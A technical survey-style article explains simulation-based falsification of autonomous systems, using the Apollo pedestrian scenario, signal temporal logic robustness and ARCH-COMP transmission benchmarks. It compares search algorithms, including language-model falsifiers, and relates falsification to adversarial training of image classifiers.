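# Simulation-based falsification of autonomous systems and its relation to adversarial training

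## What falsification and adversarial training are, and the search they share

Falsification is a method for testing autonomous systems such as driving software, aircraft controllers and robots. An engineer writes down a requirement for the system, puts the system in a simulator, and has a program search the simulator's settings for a run that breaks the requirement. Adversarial training is a machine learning method that trains a model, most often an image classifier, on inputs that a second procedure has altered to make the model do as badly as possible. The two methods developed in separate research communities and use mostly different terms, but both search a bounded set of conditions for the one in which the system does worst.

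Testers use simulators because looking for rare failures on public roads is slow and dangerous. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car is 20% safer than an average human driver. By 2026 simulation was routine, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes it as essential for testing autonomous vehicles at scale.

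### A car, a pedestrian and three numbers

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran a small search for failures in the January 2019 version of Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. In their simulator, Apollo drives a car that turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses its path. The pedestrian waits 7 to 15 seconds after the car starts moving, walks 4 to 7 metres at 1 metre per second, then stops partway across and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. The waiting time, the distance walked and the length of the hesitation determine each simulation.

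Apollo and the car it drives (the "ego vehicle") are together the *system under test*. The three numbers are the *scenario parameters*. Once a tester picks a value for each, the simulator can produce a *run*, a record of where the car and the pedestrian were at every moment. The *specification* is a precise requirement on that record. Here, the car and the pedestrian must stay more than 2.5 metres apart throughout. A *counterexample* is a scenario whose run violates the specification.

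A falsifier finds breaches of the requirement as written, so a counterexample need not be a crash, and a poorly written requirement yields failures that don't matter. Fremont and colleagues, for example, measured distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, but the car extends 2.1 metres from its centre to the front bumper and only 0.95 metres to the side. Their specification therefore allows a pedestrian half a metre ahead of the bumper but not one a metre and a half from the door.

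For each run the testers also computed the *robustness value*, written ρ, which is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian minus 2.5 metres. It is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it does not, and its size measures by how much. (This is different from a model's "adversarial robustness", which is how well the model performs under attack.) In one failing scenario the pedestrian set off after 10.54 seconds, walked 4.50 metres and hesitated for 2.67 seconds. The car came within 2.23 metres, so ρ was −0.27. In a passing scenario the pedestrian set off after 8.50 seconds, walked 4.23 metres and hesitated for 2.13 seconds. The car came no closer than 4.05 metres, so ρ was +1.55.

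Fremont and colleagues classed that second scenario as only marginally safe, despite its wide margin, because failing scenarios had similar parameters. A wide margin in one run is weak evidence about how similar scenarios will turn out. Of the 1,294 scenarios they simulated, 2% violated the specification. Most of the failures were in one cluster, with others at long start delays, and the results overall had no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

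### Falsification as minimization

Let θ stand for the list of scenario parameters and Θ for the box of values they may take, here [7, 15] × [4, 7] × [1, 3]. A falsifier has to find a θ in Θ with ρ(θ) < 0. The usual way to go about it is to attack the problem

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \rho(\theta)$$

and to stop at the first negative value. The true minimum is of no special interest, since any counterexample will do.

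A search can use the margin to decide where to look next. In the pedestrian example, a pass-or-fail verdict would be "pass" 98 times out of 100 and wouldn't show which passes were close calls. Fremont and colleagues drew scenarios at random and used ρ only to grade the runs afterwards. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used ρ to guide the search. Their sampler proposes an input, the simulator returns a run, an analyser computes the run's robustness value, and the sampler uses that value to choose the next input. Over many steps, this guided random walk visits inputs with low values more often than inputs with high ones. It can also continue past the first failure to look for a worse one. If it finds no failure, it returns the run with the smallest margin, which is useful to the designer even when the system meets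 its specification.

Every evaluation of ρ takes one run of the simulator, so each search has a *simulation budget*, the number of runs it may use. The formulation assumes that a finite list of numbers describes the scenario, so a signal like the position of a throttle pedal over 30 seconds must be reduced to a handful of values. It also assumes that the same θ always gives the same run, but Fremont and colleagues warn that some industrial simulators and driving programs are not deterministic.

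Specifications are often more complicated than a minimum distance. Engineers write them in formal languages such as signal temporal logic, which come with rules for computing ρ from a formula and a run. Tools in the annual falsification competition still typically measure how close an input comes to a violation and stop when they detect one (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

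### Why engineers search for failures instead of proving safety

The method comes from the testing of hybrid control systems, in which discrete logic governs a continuous physical process. A car with an automatic gearbox is a simple example, since its speed changes smoothly while its gear changes in steps. Abbas and colleagues developed their method from *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, an earlier paper by Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues.

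Ideally one would prove that the system never enters a bad state, but for hybrid systems in general this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every such system. Even where a proof is possible in principle, it tends to take too much computation. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2012), in *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems*, note that the effort of verification grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits it in practice to small systems. They present falsification as an alternative that can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe.

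Driving software is even harder to verify because much of it consists of large neural networks, which are difficult to analyze formally. By 2021, researchers had proved results about parts of the problem, such as that a car will not be to blame for an accident if its movements are planned by a certain rule. But Zhong and colleagues, who surveyed the field that year, knew of no method that verified a complete automated driving system.

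### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure rate

A tester with a simulator can ask more than whether a failure exists. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Suppose p(θ) gives the probability of meeting scenario θ in the real world. In the notation used so far, the tasks are:

- falsification, which seeks any θ with ρ(θ) < 0;
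- most-likely failure analysis, which seeks the θ that maximizes p(θ) among those with ρ(θ) < 0;
- failure probability estimation, which computes the chance that ρ(θ) < 0 when nature draws θ from p.

Falsification doesn't need p. This makes it easy to set up, but it also means that a counterexample may describe something that almost never happens. The results of the other two tasks are only as accurate as the probabilities they use. Fremont and colleagues gave each of their three parameters a uniform distribution, which makes every failing scenario equally likely, so there was no likeliest failure to find. Their 2% estimates the failure probability to within about 0.8 percentage points, given 1,294 random draws, but only for pedestrians whose delays and hesitations are spread evenly over the box, and those of real pedestrians may well not be.

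The tasks also differ in what a fruitless search is worth. If all 1,294 random draws had passed, the testers could have said with 95% confidence that the failure rate under their distribution was below about 0.23%. A guided search that came up empty would support no such statement, at least not directly, because it does not draw its scenarios from p. One remedy is importance sampling. The tester deliberately draws from another distribution q that makes failures common, then multiplies each failure by p(θ)/q(θ) to correct for having favoured it:

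$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}\, \mathbb{1}\{\rho(\theta_i) < 0\}$$

Corso and colleagues explain that a good sampling distribution q concentrates on the failures, so the tester must first find a fair number of them. Estimating the failure probability therefore includes the search for failures as a subroutine. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate topics.

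### Adversarial training and the common form

Adversarial training starts from an embarrassing fact about image classifiers, which is that a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can flip the answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the remedy in the form that later work on the subject took up:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

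Here w is the model's weights, x an image, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The *perturbation set* S contains the changes δ that the adversary may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than some small amount. The formula describes a loop. For each training image, an *inner solver* searches for the change that raises the loss most, given the current weights. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The inner solver then has to start again, because the old perturbation may no longer be the worst for the new weights.

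Adversarial training is closer to the pedestrian search when the adversary varies a few physical quantities instead of individual pixels. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) replaces x + δ with a transformed image T(x, Δ), where Δ is a rotation of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each of two directions. The inner solver then searches a box with three adjustable numbers, as the pedestrian search did.

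To line up the two problems exactly, freeze the weights, write ρ(θ; w) for the robustness value of a system with weights w, and define the loss as the negative of the margin, L = −ρ. Then

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(w, \theta) \;=\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \,[-\rho(\theta; w)] \;=\; -\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \rho(\theta; w).$$

The scenario with the highest loss is the one with the lowest margin, so a falsifier is the inner solver of adversarial training without the training loop. With the loop added, training means choosing the weights w that make the worst-case margin as large as possible, max over w of min over θ of ρ(θ; w). The average over images can become an average over different intersections or starting positions, each with its own box to search.

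ρ crosses zero exactly where failure begins, but the losses commonly used to train classifiers have no fixed value that marks an error. A classifier's margin does have one. The margin is the score the classifier gives the correct label minus the highest score it gives any other, and it turns negative exactly when the classifier errs. Attacks on classifiers already use similar quantities. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes an attack by Carlini and Wagner based on the gap between the score of the attacker's target label and the highest score among the other labels.

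Dreossi and colleagues also give a practical reason for the substitution L = −ρ. A classifier inside a car makes many harmless mistakes, such as mislabelling a vehicle too far away to matter. A loss on the classifier's labels penalizes all mistakes alike, whereas a robustness value for the whole car reflects only those that reduce the margin by which the car meets its specification. They therefore argue that system-level requirements should guide both the search for bad inputs and the retraining.

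### Climbing with gradients and searching without them

The two problems have the same form, but the same method does not solve both equally well. For small pixel changes, the standard inner solver is projected gradient ascent. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has left the perturbation set back in, and repeats. It may stop at a local maximum instead of the highest loss in the set. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, often far apart, but at nearly the same loss. If almost all local maxima have similar loss, it hardly matters which one the solver reaches. They acknowledge that an isolated maximum with much higher loss could still exist, though none of their runs found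 one.

Gradient ascent is less reliable when there are only a few physical parameters. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested it on the three numbers that define an image's rotation and shift. The loss had many low peaks where the ascent got stuck, and trying a fixed grid of combinations gave a far stronger attack. A plausible explanation is that with thousands of pixels some direction nearly always leads upward, whereas a point in three dimensions can easily be higher than everything around it. Simulators make the problem worse, since a small change in θ may switch the software from braking to driving on, which makes ρ jump. Even without a jump, ρ can have a kink, where it has no gradient. In the pedestrian example, the minimum distance depends on a single moment of closest approach, and a kink can occur where a change in θ switches that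 moment from one part of the run to another.

Three inner solvers recur in the literature, and Engstrom and colleagues compared all three. One is gradient ascent, and another is *grid search*, which tries every combination of evenly spaced values. Their grid had 5 values for each shift and 31 for the rotation, or 775 combinations, and it cut a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 93% to 3%. Grid search becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and allowing just two settings for each gives 2 to the power of 3,072 images to check.

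*Random sampling* draws k combinations and keeps the worst. Engstrom and colleagues used it with k = 10 for training, where a full grid would have been too slow, and training took roughly six times as long as usual. As a falsifier, random sampling works less well when failures are rarer. At the pedestrian example's 2% failure rate, 100 random runs have an 87% chance of including at least one counterexample. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is one in ten thousand, so a search needs some form of guidance.

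Gradient ascent requires access to the model's internals. Grid search and random sampling are forms of *black-box search*, which needs only to submit inputs and observe outputs. The internals do not have to be secret. Anyone can read Apollo's source code, but differentiating a closest approach through the software, the vehicle's physics and the simulated sensors is hard, so testers treat the whole assembly as a black box that takes parameters and returns a robustness value.

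Some methods narrow this divide. Some researchers replace ρ with a smooth approximation so that gradients exist, which helps if the simulator is differentiable too. Others train a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation of the system, and search that instead. Dreossi and colleagues describe attackers who do this to a classifier they can only query. They compute an attack on the surrogate, try it on the real classifier, and, if it fails, retrain the surrogate on the classifier's answer. Khandait and colleagues describe a falsification tool that uses much the same loop for models that take hours to simulate once. It looks for failures in the surrogate, checks each on the original model, and uses the false alarms to improve the surrogate.

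## An automatic transmission model and the algorithms that search it

Researchers have compared falsification algorithms on a simulated car with an automatic gearbox since at least 2015. The model takes two input signals, throttle and brake, and returns the car's speed, engine speed and gear. It is now one of the benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between tools that test or verify hybrid systems, whose organizers have published falsification results since 2017. AT1, one of the ten requirements for the model, is that the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Anyone who has driven a car can guess how to violate this requirement, but several of the competing algorithms fail to do so in 1,500 runs.

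### From a formula to a margin

A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) starts from comparisons such as "speed is below 120" and joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that refer to stretches of time. "Always", written G, means that something holds at every moment in an interval. "Eventually", written F, means that it holds at some moment in the interval. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, restate the standard rules for turning a formula φ and a run s into a robustness value at time t. Each rule computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts:

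$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \ge 0,\, s, t) &= h(s(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\, s, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, s, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\, s, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, s, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, s, t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\, s, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1, s, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, s, t)\big) \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, s, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\, t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s, t') \\
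\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, s, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\, t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s, t')
\end{aligned}
$$

"And" takes the smaller margin because a run that must meet two conditions is only as safe as the condition it comes closest to breaking. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the interval, and "eventually" is an "or" over the same moments. In the pedestrian example, ρ(θ) is the value of the whole formula at time 0 for the run that the scenario parameters θ produce. A value of exactly 0 does not show whether the run satisfies the formula.

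STL also has an "until" operator, which requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. Its definition varies slightly between authors, and the difference can change whether a signal satisfies a formula. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, give the example of a signal x with the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at 0, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. Their formula requires x to be at least 0 until, at some moment between 4 and 9 seconds, it is below 10. At 5 seconds x is 1 unit above 10, which gives −1. At 7 seconds x is 12 units below 10 and its lowest earlier value is 3, which gives min(12, 3) = 3. The formula takes the larger of the two results, so ρ = +3. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' version requires the first condition to hold also at the moment the second becomes true. Since x is −2 at 7 seconds, the result for that moment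 drops to −2, and the larger result is now the one at 5 seconds, so ρ = −1.

### A near miss and a counterexample

For AT1, the rules reduce to a single subtraction:

$$\rho = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20} \text{speed}(t)$$

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues make the search finite-dimensional by describing the throttle with seven numbers between 0 and 100 and the brake with three numbers between 0 and 325. These numbers, called control points, are the values at evenly spaced moments in a 50-second run, and a smooth curve fills in the rest. Each scenario is therefore a point in a ten-dimensional box.

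In one scenario, the throttle is at 100 for the first three control points (at 0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds) and at 0 for the other four, with no braking. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, so ρ is +0.42. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. In the other scenario, all seven throttle values are 100, so the throttle stays open instead of starting to close after 16.7 seconds. The car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, and ρ is −0.21.

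In the second scenario, the throttle and brake values are at a corner of the box, and even there the car exceeds the limit by only 0.21. Any violation must therefore lie close to that corner. Four throttle values and two brake values most influence the first 20 seconds. If, for illustration, a violation required each of these six values to lie in the outermost tenth of its range, a uniform random draw would have a one-in-a-million chance of meeting that condition. In the 2026 competition, random sampling found no violation of AT1 in ten trials of 1,500 runs each. At one in a million per run, those 15,000 runs would have had about a 1.5% chance of finding one.

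### Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization

*Simulated annealing* is a random walk that tends downhill. It starts at a random scenario and repeats four steps:

1. Change the current scenario θ slightly to get a candidate θ′.
2. Simulate θ′ and compute ρ(θ′).
3. If ρ(θ′) is lower than ρ(θ), move to θ′. If it is higher, move anyway with probability exp(−(ρ(θ′) − ρ(θ))/T).
4. Lower the "temperature" T a little and go back to step 1.

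Simulated annealing can escape a local minimum because it sometimes accepts steps that raise the margin. It accepts a step that raises the margin by 2 about 14% of the time at T = 1 and almost never at T = 0.2, so lowering T makes the search explore widely at first and settle into a minimum later. Other stochastic searches in use include genetic algorithms and the cross-entropy method.

The competition's example is ATheNA, which relies on S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox for falsification that researchers have also used inside a controller's training loop. ATheNA combines the robustness value with a function written by an engineer. For AT1, the robustness value makes up 40% of the score. The engineer's function makes up the other 60% and rewards a high throttle over the first 17 seconds and a low brake over the first 25. This function nearly describes an input that falsifies AT1, but Khandait and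 colleagues report that ATheNA failed to find one in all ten trials. The function may be partly responsible, since it ignores the throttle after 17 seconds and would give the near miss above an almost perfect score.

*Bayesian optimization* spends more computation on choosing each run. As Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) describe in *Part-X*, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the runs so far. For any untried scenario, the model gives a predicted margin μ and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the scenarios already tried. The algorithm then simulates the scenario with the largest *expected improvement* on the lowest margin found so far, ρ*:

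$$\text{EI}(\theta) = (\rho^* - \mu)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho^* - \mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\rho^* - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 5. One candidate has a predicted margin of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5, so it will probably bring a small gain, and its expected improvement is 1.00. Another has a worse predicted margin of 8 but an uncertainty of 6. Its expected improvement is 1.19, so the algorithm tries it first. After the run, the algorithm refits the model and chooses again.

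Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, entered the competition with a Bayesian optimizer that tries to falsify all of a model's requirements together. It samples 100 scenarios, then picks the rest one at a time, dropping each requirement once it finds a counterexample. It had 1,500 runs for all ten transmission requirements, while the other tools could use 1,500 for each, so its results look worse than they would with the same number of runs per requirement. It falsified AT1 in five of ten trials when the input format was fixed and in none when its team chose the format.

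### Searching a copy of the car

ARIsTEO, mentioned earlier, searches a surrogate model and uses false alarms to improve it. The surrogate is a linear equation that predicts each output from its two previous values and two earlier inputs. ARIsTEO needs only one run of the real model to start, but it never found an input that violated AT1.

FReaK, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026, also uses a surrogate but searches it differently. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, describe its loop:

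1. Simulate the car, and compute up to 20 extra quantities from the measured ones, chosen so that together they evolve almost linearly. (This is called Koopman linearization.)
2. Compute the set of states that the linear surrogate can reach.
3. Encode the STL formula as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and have a solver find the surrogate's run with the lowest robustness value.
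4. Simulate that input on the real model. If it does not break the requirement, add the run to the data and refit.

FReaK falsified AT1 in every trial, after fewer than five runs on average. Its linear surrogate suits this requirement well because a linear function on a box always takes its lowest value at a corner. Even a rough linear model can therefore lead the solver directly to full throttle, provided it gets the direction of each effect right. ARIsTEO's surrogate is also linear, but ARIsTEO searches it with S-TaLiRo's general-purpose optimizer, which has the same difficulty reaching a corner as it would on the real model.

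A third surrogate tool, FlexiFal, comes close to adversarial training. One of its two algorithms trains a neural network to imitate the system, then attacks that network with methods written to test the adversarial robustness of neural networks. In effect, it runs an inner solver on a learned imitation of the car. FlexiFal's team entered the other algorithm, which uses a decision tree.

### When engine speed hides road speed

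AT1 concerns a single quantity. Requirement AT6a combines two: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is

$$\rho = \max\big(-\rho(A),\; \rho(B)\big)$$

Suppose the engine peaks at 4,500 revolutions, which makes −ρ(A) equal to 1,500. If the car's early speed peaks at 20, then ρ(B) is 15 and ρ is 1,500. If it peaks at 40, then ρ(B) is −5 and ρ is still 1,500. The second run already meets one of the two conditions for a violation, but the search can't detect this because both runs have the same score. If the engineer had measured the engine in thousands of revolutions, −ρ(A) would be 1.5 and the two runs would score 15 and 1.5. A change of units can thus change which scenarios look promising, even though it has no physical meaning. Falsification researchers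 call this the *scale problem*.

ForeSee avoids comparing the two quantities at all. It measures the margin of one part of the formula at a time and treats the rest as simply true or false. Since some choices of part work better than others, it has to search for a good one too:

1. Starting from the whole formula, choose which part to follow, then a part of that part, and so on down to a single comparison. The choice favours parts that have led to low margins before, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. This is *Monte Carlo tree search*.
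2. Run an evolutionary optimizer called CMA-ES on the chosen comparison for ten generations. Each generation draws a batch of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best, and shifts and stretches the distribution towards them.
3. Credit the result to the choices that led there, and start again at the top.

ForeSee is built on Breach, another Matlab toolbox for falsification. In the competition's fixed input format, it broke AT6a in 108 runs on average, against 157 for random sampling. On AT6c, a version with a higher speed limit over a longer time, the averages were 149 and 327. These gains are modest. ForeSee also broke AT1, which involves only one quantity, in eight of ten trials.

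### Learning an automaton, or learning to drive badly

FalCAuN models the car as a *Mealy machine*, a diagram with finitely many states in which each input produces an output and leads to a next state. Every 2 seconds, FalCAuN can set the throttle to 0, 50 or 100 and the brake to 0 or 325, which gives six possible inputs. It learns the diagram from the car's responses. A model checker, a program that searches such diagrams exhaustively, then looks for a path that breaks the requirement. FalCAuN runs this path on the simulator and, if the car's behavior differs from the diagram, corrects the diagram and repeats the search.

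The coarse grid helps with AT1 because the input that violates it is a single move (full throttle, no brake) made ten times in a row. FalCAuN falsified AT1 in every trial, after 448 runs. It can then reuse the machine for other requirements. However, it partly ignores what happens between its time steps, so some of its counterexamples don't count as violations under the standard rules for ρ. Partly for this reason, the organizers could not confirm its results on CC4, a requirement for a chain of cars.

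CRLFal chooses the input step by step during the run, whereas the other algorithms fix the whole input before the run starts. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. One neural network takes the car's current outputs and chooses the next throttle and brake. A monitor computes how much the behaviour so far has contributed to a violation, which serves as the reward. A second network learns to predict the total reward that will follow from each choice, and the first adjusts its choices to raise that prediction. The reward is available at every step, while ρ usually gives one number per run. CRLFal found a violation of AT1 in every trial, after 31 runs on average.

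### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in 2026. For each requirement, a tool gets ten trials of at most 1,500 runs each. In one format the team chooses how to describe the input signals, and in the other the organizers fix the description. Khandait and colleagues count the trials that found a counterexample and the runs those trials took. The teams run the experiments on their own machines and submit the inputs they found. The organizers check these inputs if their validation software supports the model. The check rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because a pedal angle that must stay below 61.2 degrees had been rounded to exactly 61.2 in the submitted file.

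The table gives results for six requirements in the fixed format. Each cell has the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the mean number of runs in those trials. The CC requirements concern a chain of five cars, and the inputs are the first car's throttle and brake.

| | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
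| AT51 | 10 (21) | 10 (14) | 10 (86) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) | 10 (10) |
| AT6b | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| CC2 | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (84) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1) | 10 (15) |
| CC4 | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | no result | 1 (1,387) |
| CC5 | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |

Random sampling failed on AT1, but it broke nine of the ten transmission requirements in every trial. On AT51, which forbids the car from leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it, random sampling needed about half as many runs as CRLFal. On CC2, which requires the gap between the last two cars to reach 15 at least once in every 30 seconds, it needed 12 runs, while ForeSee failed in all ten trials. ForeSee's remedy for mismatched units does not help there because CC2 concerns a single gap. A guided search is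 worth its complexity only when failures are rare, and in many of these benchmarks they are common.

CRLFal has the strongest record on the two models for which it has results. With a budget of only 100 runs, it succeeded in every trial on 15 of their 16 requirements and in eight trials on the remaining one. These results are little evidence of how it would perform on the other models.

The averages can also be misleading because they leave out unsuccessful trials. On CCx, which requires all four gaps in the chain to stay above 7.5, ATheNA averaged 47 runs and random sampling averaged 397, but ATheNA succeeded in three trials and random sampling in six.

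Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. They point out that no tool was ahead everywhere, that some teams covered only part of the requirements, and that some tuned their tools for each requirement. ATheNA's team, for example, wrote its hints after reverse-engineering the models. The run counts do not include this work, which an engineer would have to repeat for a new system.

### Language models as falsifiers

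GLLMPro, one of the two newcomers in 2026, uses a large language model to propose the inputs. Its prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the input signals, and the robustness values of earlier attempts. The language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, returns up to eight candidates at a time. GLLMPro discards invalid or repeated candidates, which don't count toward its budget of runs, and simulates the rest. It found a violation of AT1 on the first run in all ten trials.

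Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, which requests one candidate per run. They add two kinds of feedback to the prompt: the output signals at a few moments, and the moment that determined the robustness value. For the near miss above, the second would be a note that ρ came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds. They tested the tool with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, in the format where the team chooses how to describe the inputs. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 of them, mostly ahead of FReaK, which Bak also helped to write. On six requirements, it succeeded on the first run in every trial.

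It also failed in every trial on four requirements: AT51, AT54, a variant of a requirement for a magnetic levitation controller, and the steam condenser requirement discussed below. It was allowed only 100 runs per trial instead of 1,500, which may have reduced its number of successes. AT51 and AT54 concern gears, which change in whole steps, so the robustness value stays flat over large regions and the history in the prompt gives little indication of which inputs to try next. FReaK found violations of both in every trial, in fewer than nine runs on average.

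The first-try successes have at least three possible explanations. The language models may infer from the signal names what a throttle does. They may have memorized the benchmark, since the transmission model and years of competition results were public before their training. Or they may try extreme values first, which works on requirements that are violated at a corner of the input space.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with the still smaller GPT-5-nano. They first removed the signal names and the requirement from the prompt, leaving only numbered inputs, their ranges and the scores so far. GPT-5-nano still broke AT1 in nine trials out of ten, after 25 runs on average. With the names and the requirement restored, it succeeded in every trial, after 1.4 runs on average. The added context explains the drop from 25 runs to 1.4, but not why the model did so much better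 without it than random sampling, which found no violation in 15,000 runs. Even without that context, the model might have recalled the benchmark, because seven inputs that range up to 100 and three that range up to 325 may be enough to identify it.

Another of the six first-try successes did not depend on names. On NNx, a requirement for the levitation controller, GPT-5-nano succeeded on its first run in every trial with the bare prompt, before seeing any scores. Its default guess must therefore be a counterexample. A falsifier that began with the middle of the box and a few corners might do as well without a language model, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare their tool only with the competition's entrants and uniform random sampling. Even the comparison with random sampling is doubtful for NNx and the F-16 aircraft model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report zero successes for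 random sampling on both, but Khandait and colleagues state in their 2025 report that nobody assessed random sampling on either in that format.

Context can also hurt performance. On CC5, a complicated requirement about two of the gaps between cars, GPT-5-nano succeeded in all ten trials without names but in only five with them. GLLMPro, which always includes the names, did worse on CC5 than random sampling. But it was the only tool in the 2026 fixed format to break the hard variant of the levitation requirement in every trial. It took 170 runs on average, which suggests it was searching rather than recalling an answer.

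Tests on unpublished models with uninformative signal names would better distinguish these explanations. Since 2025 the competition has included five similar models, which are automatically generated and have outputs with names like "b", but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test on them. GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per run on the transmission model, so the method is useful mainly when the simulation itself is slow or expensive.

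### What a failed search proves

None of the 15,000 random runs violated AT1, which shows with 95% confidence that violations fill less than 0.02% of the box, though violations do exist. The guided searches of ATheNA and ARIsTEO failed just as often, but their failures do not establish even this bound.

The steam condenser is a more worrying case. It is a simulated industrial plant whose controller is a recurrent neural network, and its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. In 2025, FReaK broke this requirement in all ten trials, after 45 runs on average. The benchmark was unchanged in 2026, but FReaK, the only tool known to break the requirement, did not take part, and none of the tools that reported a result found a violation. Someone who read only the 2026 results might wrongly conclude that the controller was safe.

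Part-X, the algorithm that Pedrielli and colleagues introduced, is an attempt to get a usable conclusion from a search that finds nothing. It estimates the *falsification volume*, the share of the box in which the system breaks its requirement. If every scenario in the box is equally likely, this is also the failure probability. It works as follows:

1. Simulate some scenarios in the box, choosing part of them by expected improvement, and fit a Gaussian process.
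2. Use the Gaussian process to compute a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of ρ across the region. If even the pessimistic estimate is positive everywhere, label the region safe. If even the optimistic one is negative everywhere, label it failing.
3. Cut any undecided region in two and repeat the procedure on each part. Keep sampling the labelled regions as well, and withdraw a label if new runs contradict it.
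4. When the budget runs out, add up the volume in which the Gaussian processes predict a negative ρ.

Each region has its own Gaussian process, so a jump in ρ at one place need not make predictions less accurate elsewhere. However, the guarantees that Pedrielli and colleagues prove assume that each Gaussian process fits its region well and that its smoothness settings are known.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simplified F-16 with an automatic system that steers the aircraft away from the ground. The search varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. They repeated the search 50 times from each starting altitude, with 5,000 runs per search. From 2,300 feet, every search found a crash, and the 95% confidence interval for the falsification volume was 0.0671% to 0.0702%. Random sampling gave 0.0679%, which is within that interval.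 From 2,338.4 feet, four of the 50 searches found a crash, while 250,000 random runs found none, and the interval was 0 to 0.0009%. From 2,350 feet, no search found a crash, and the interval was 0 to 0.000005%. Pedrielli and colleagues call the last result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to accept a risk that small or continue sampling.

The interval for 2,338.4 feet includes 0 even though four of the searches had found crashes. This can happen because Pedrielli and colleagues compute the interval from how much the estimate varies between repeated searches, and estimates that vary little can still be wrong.

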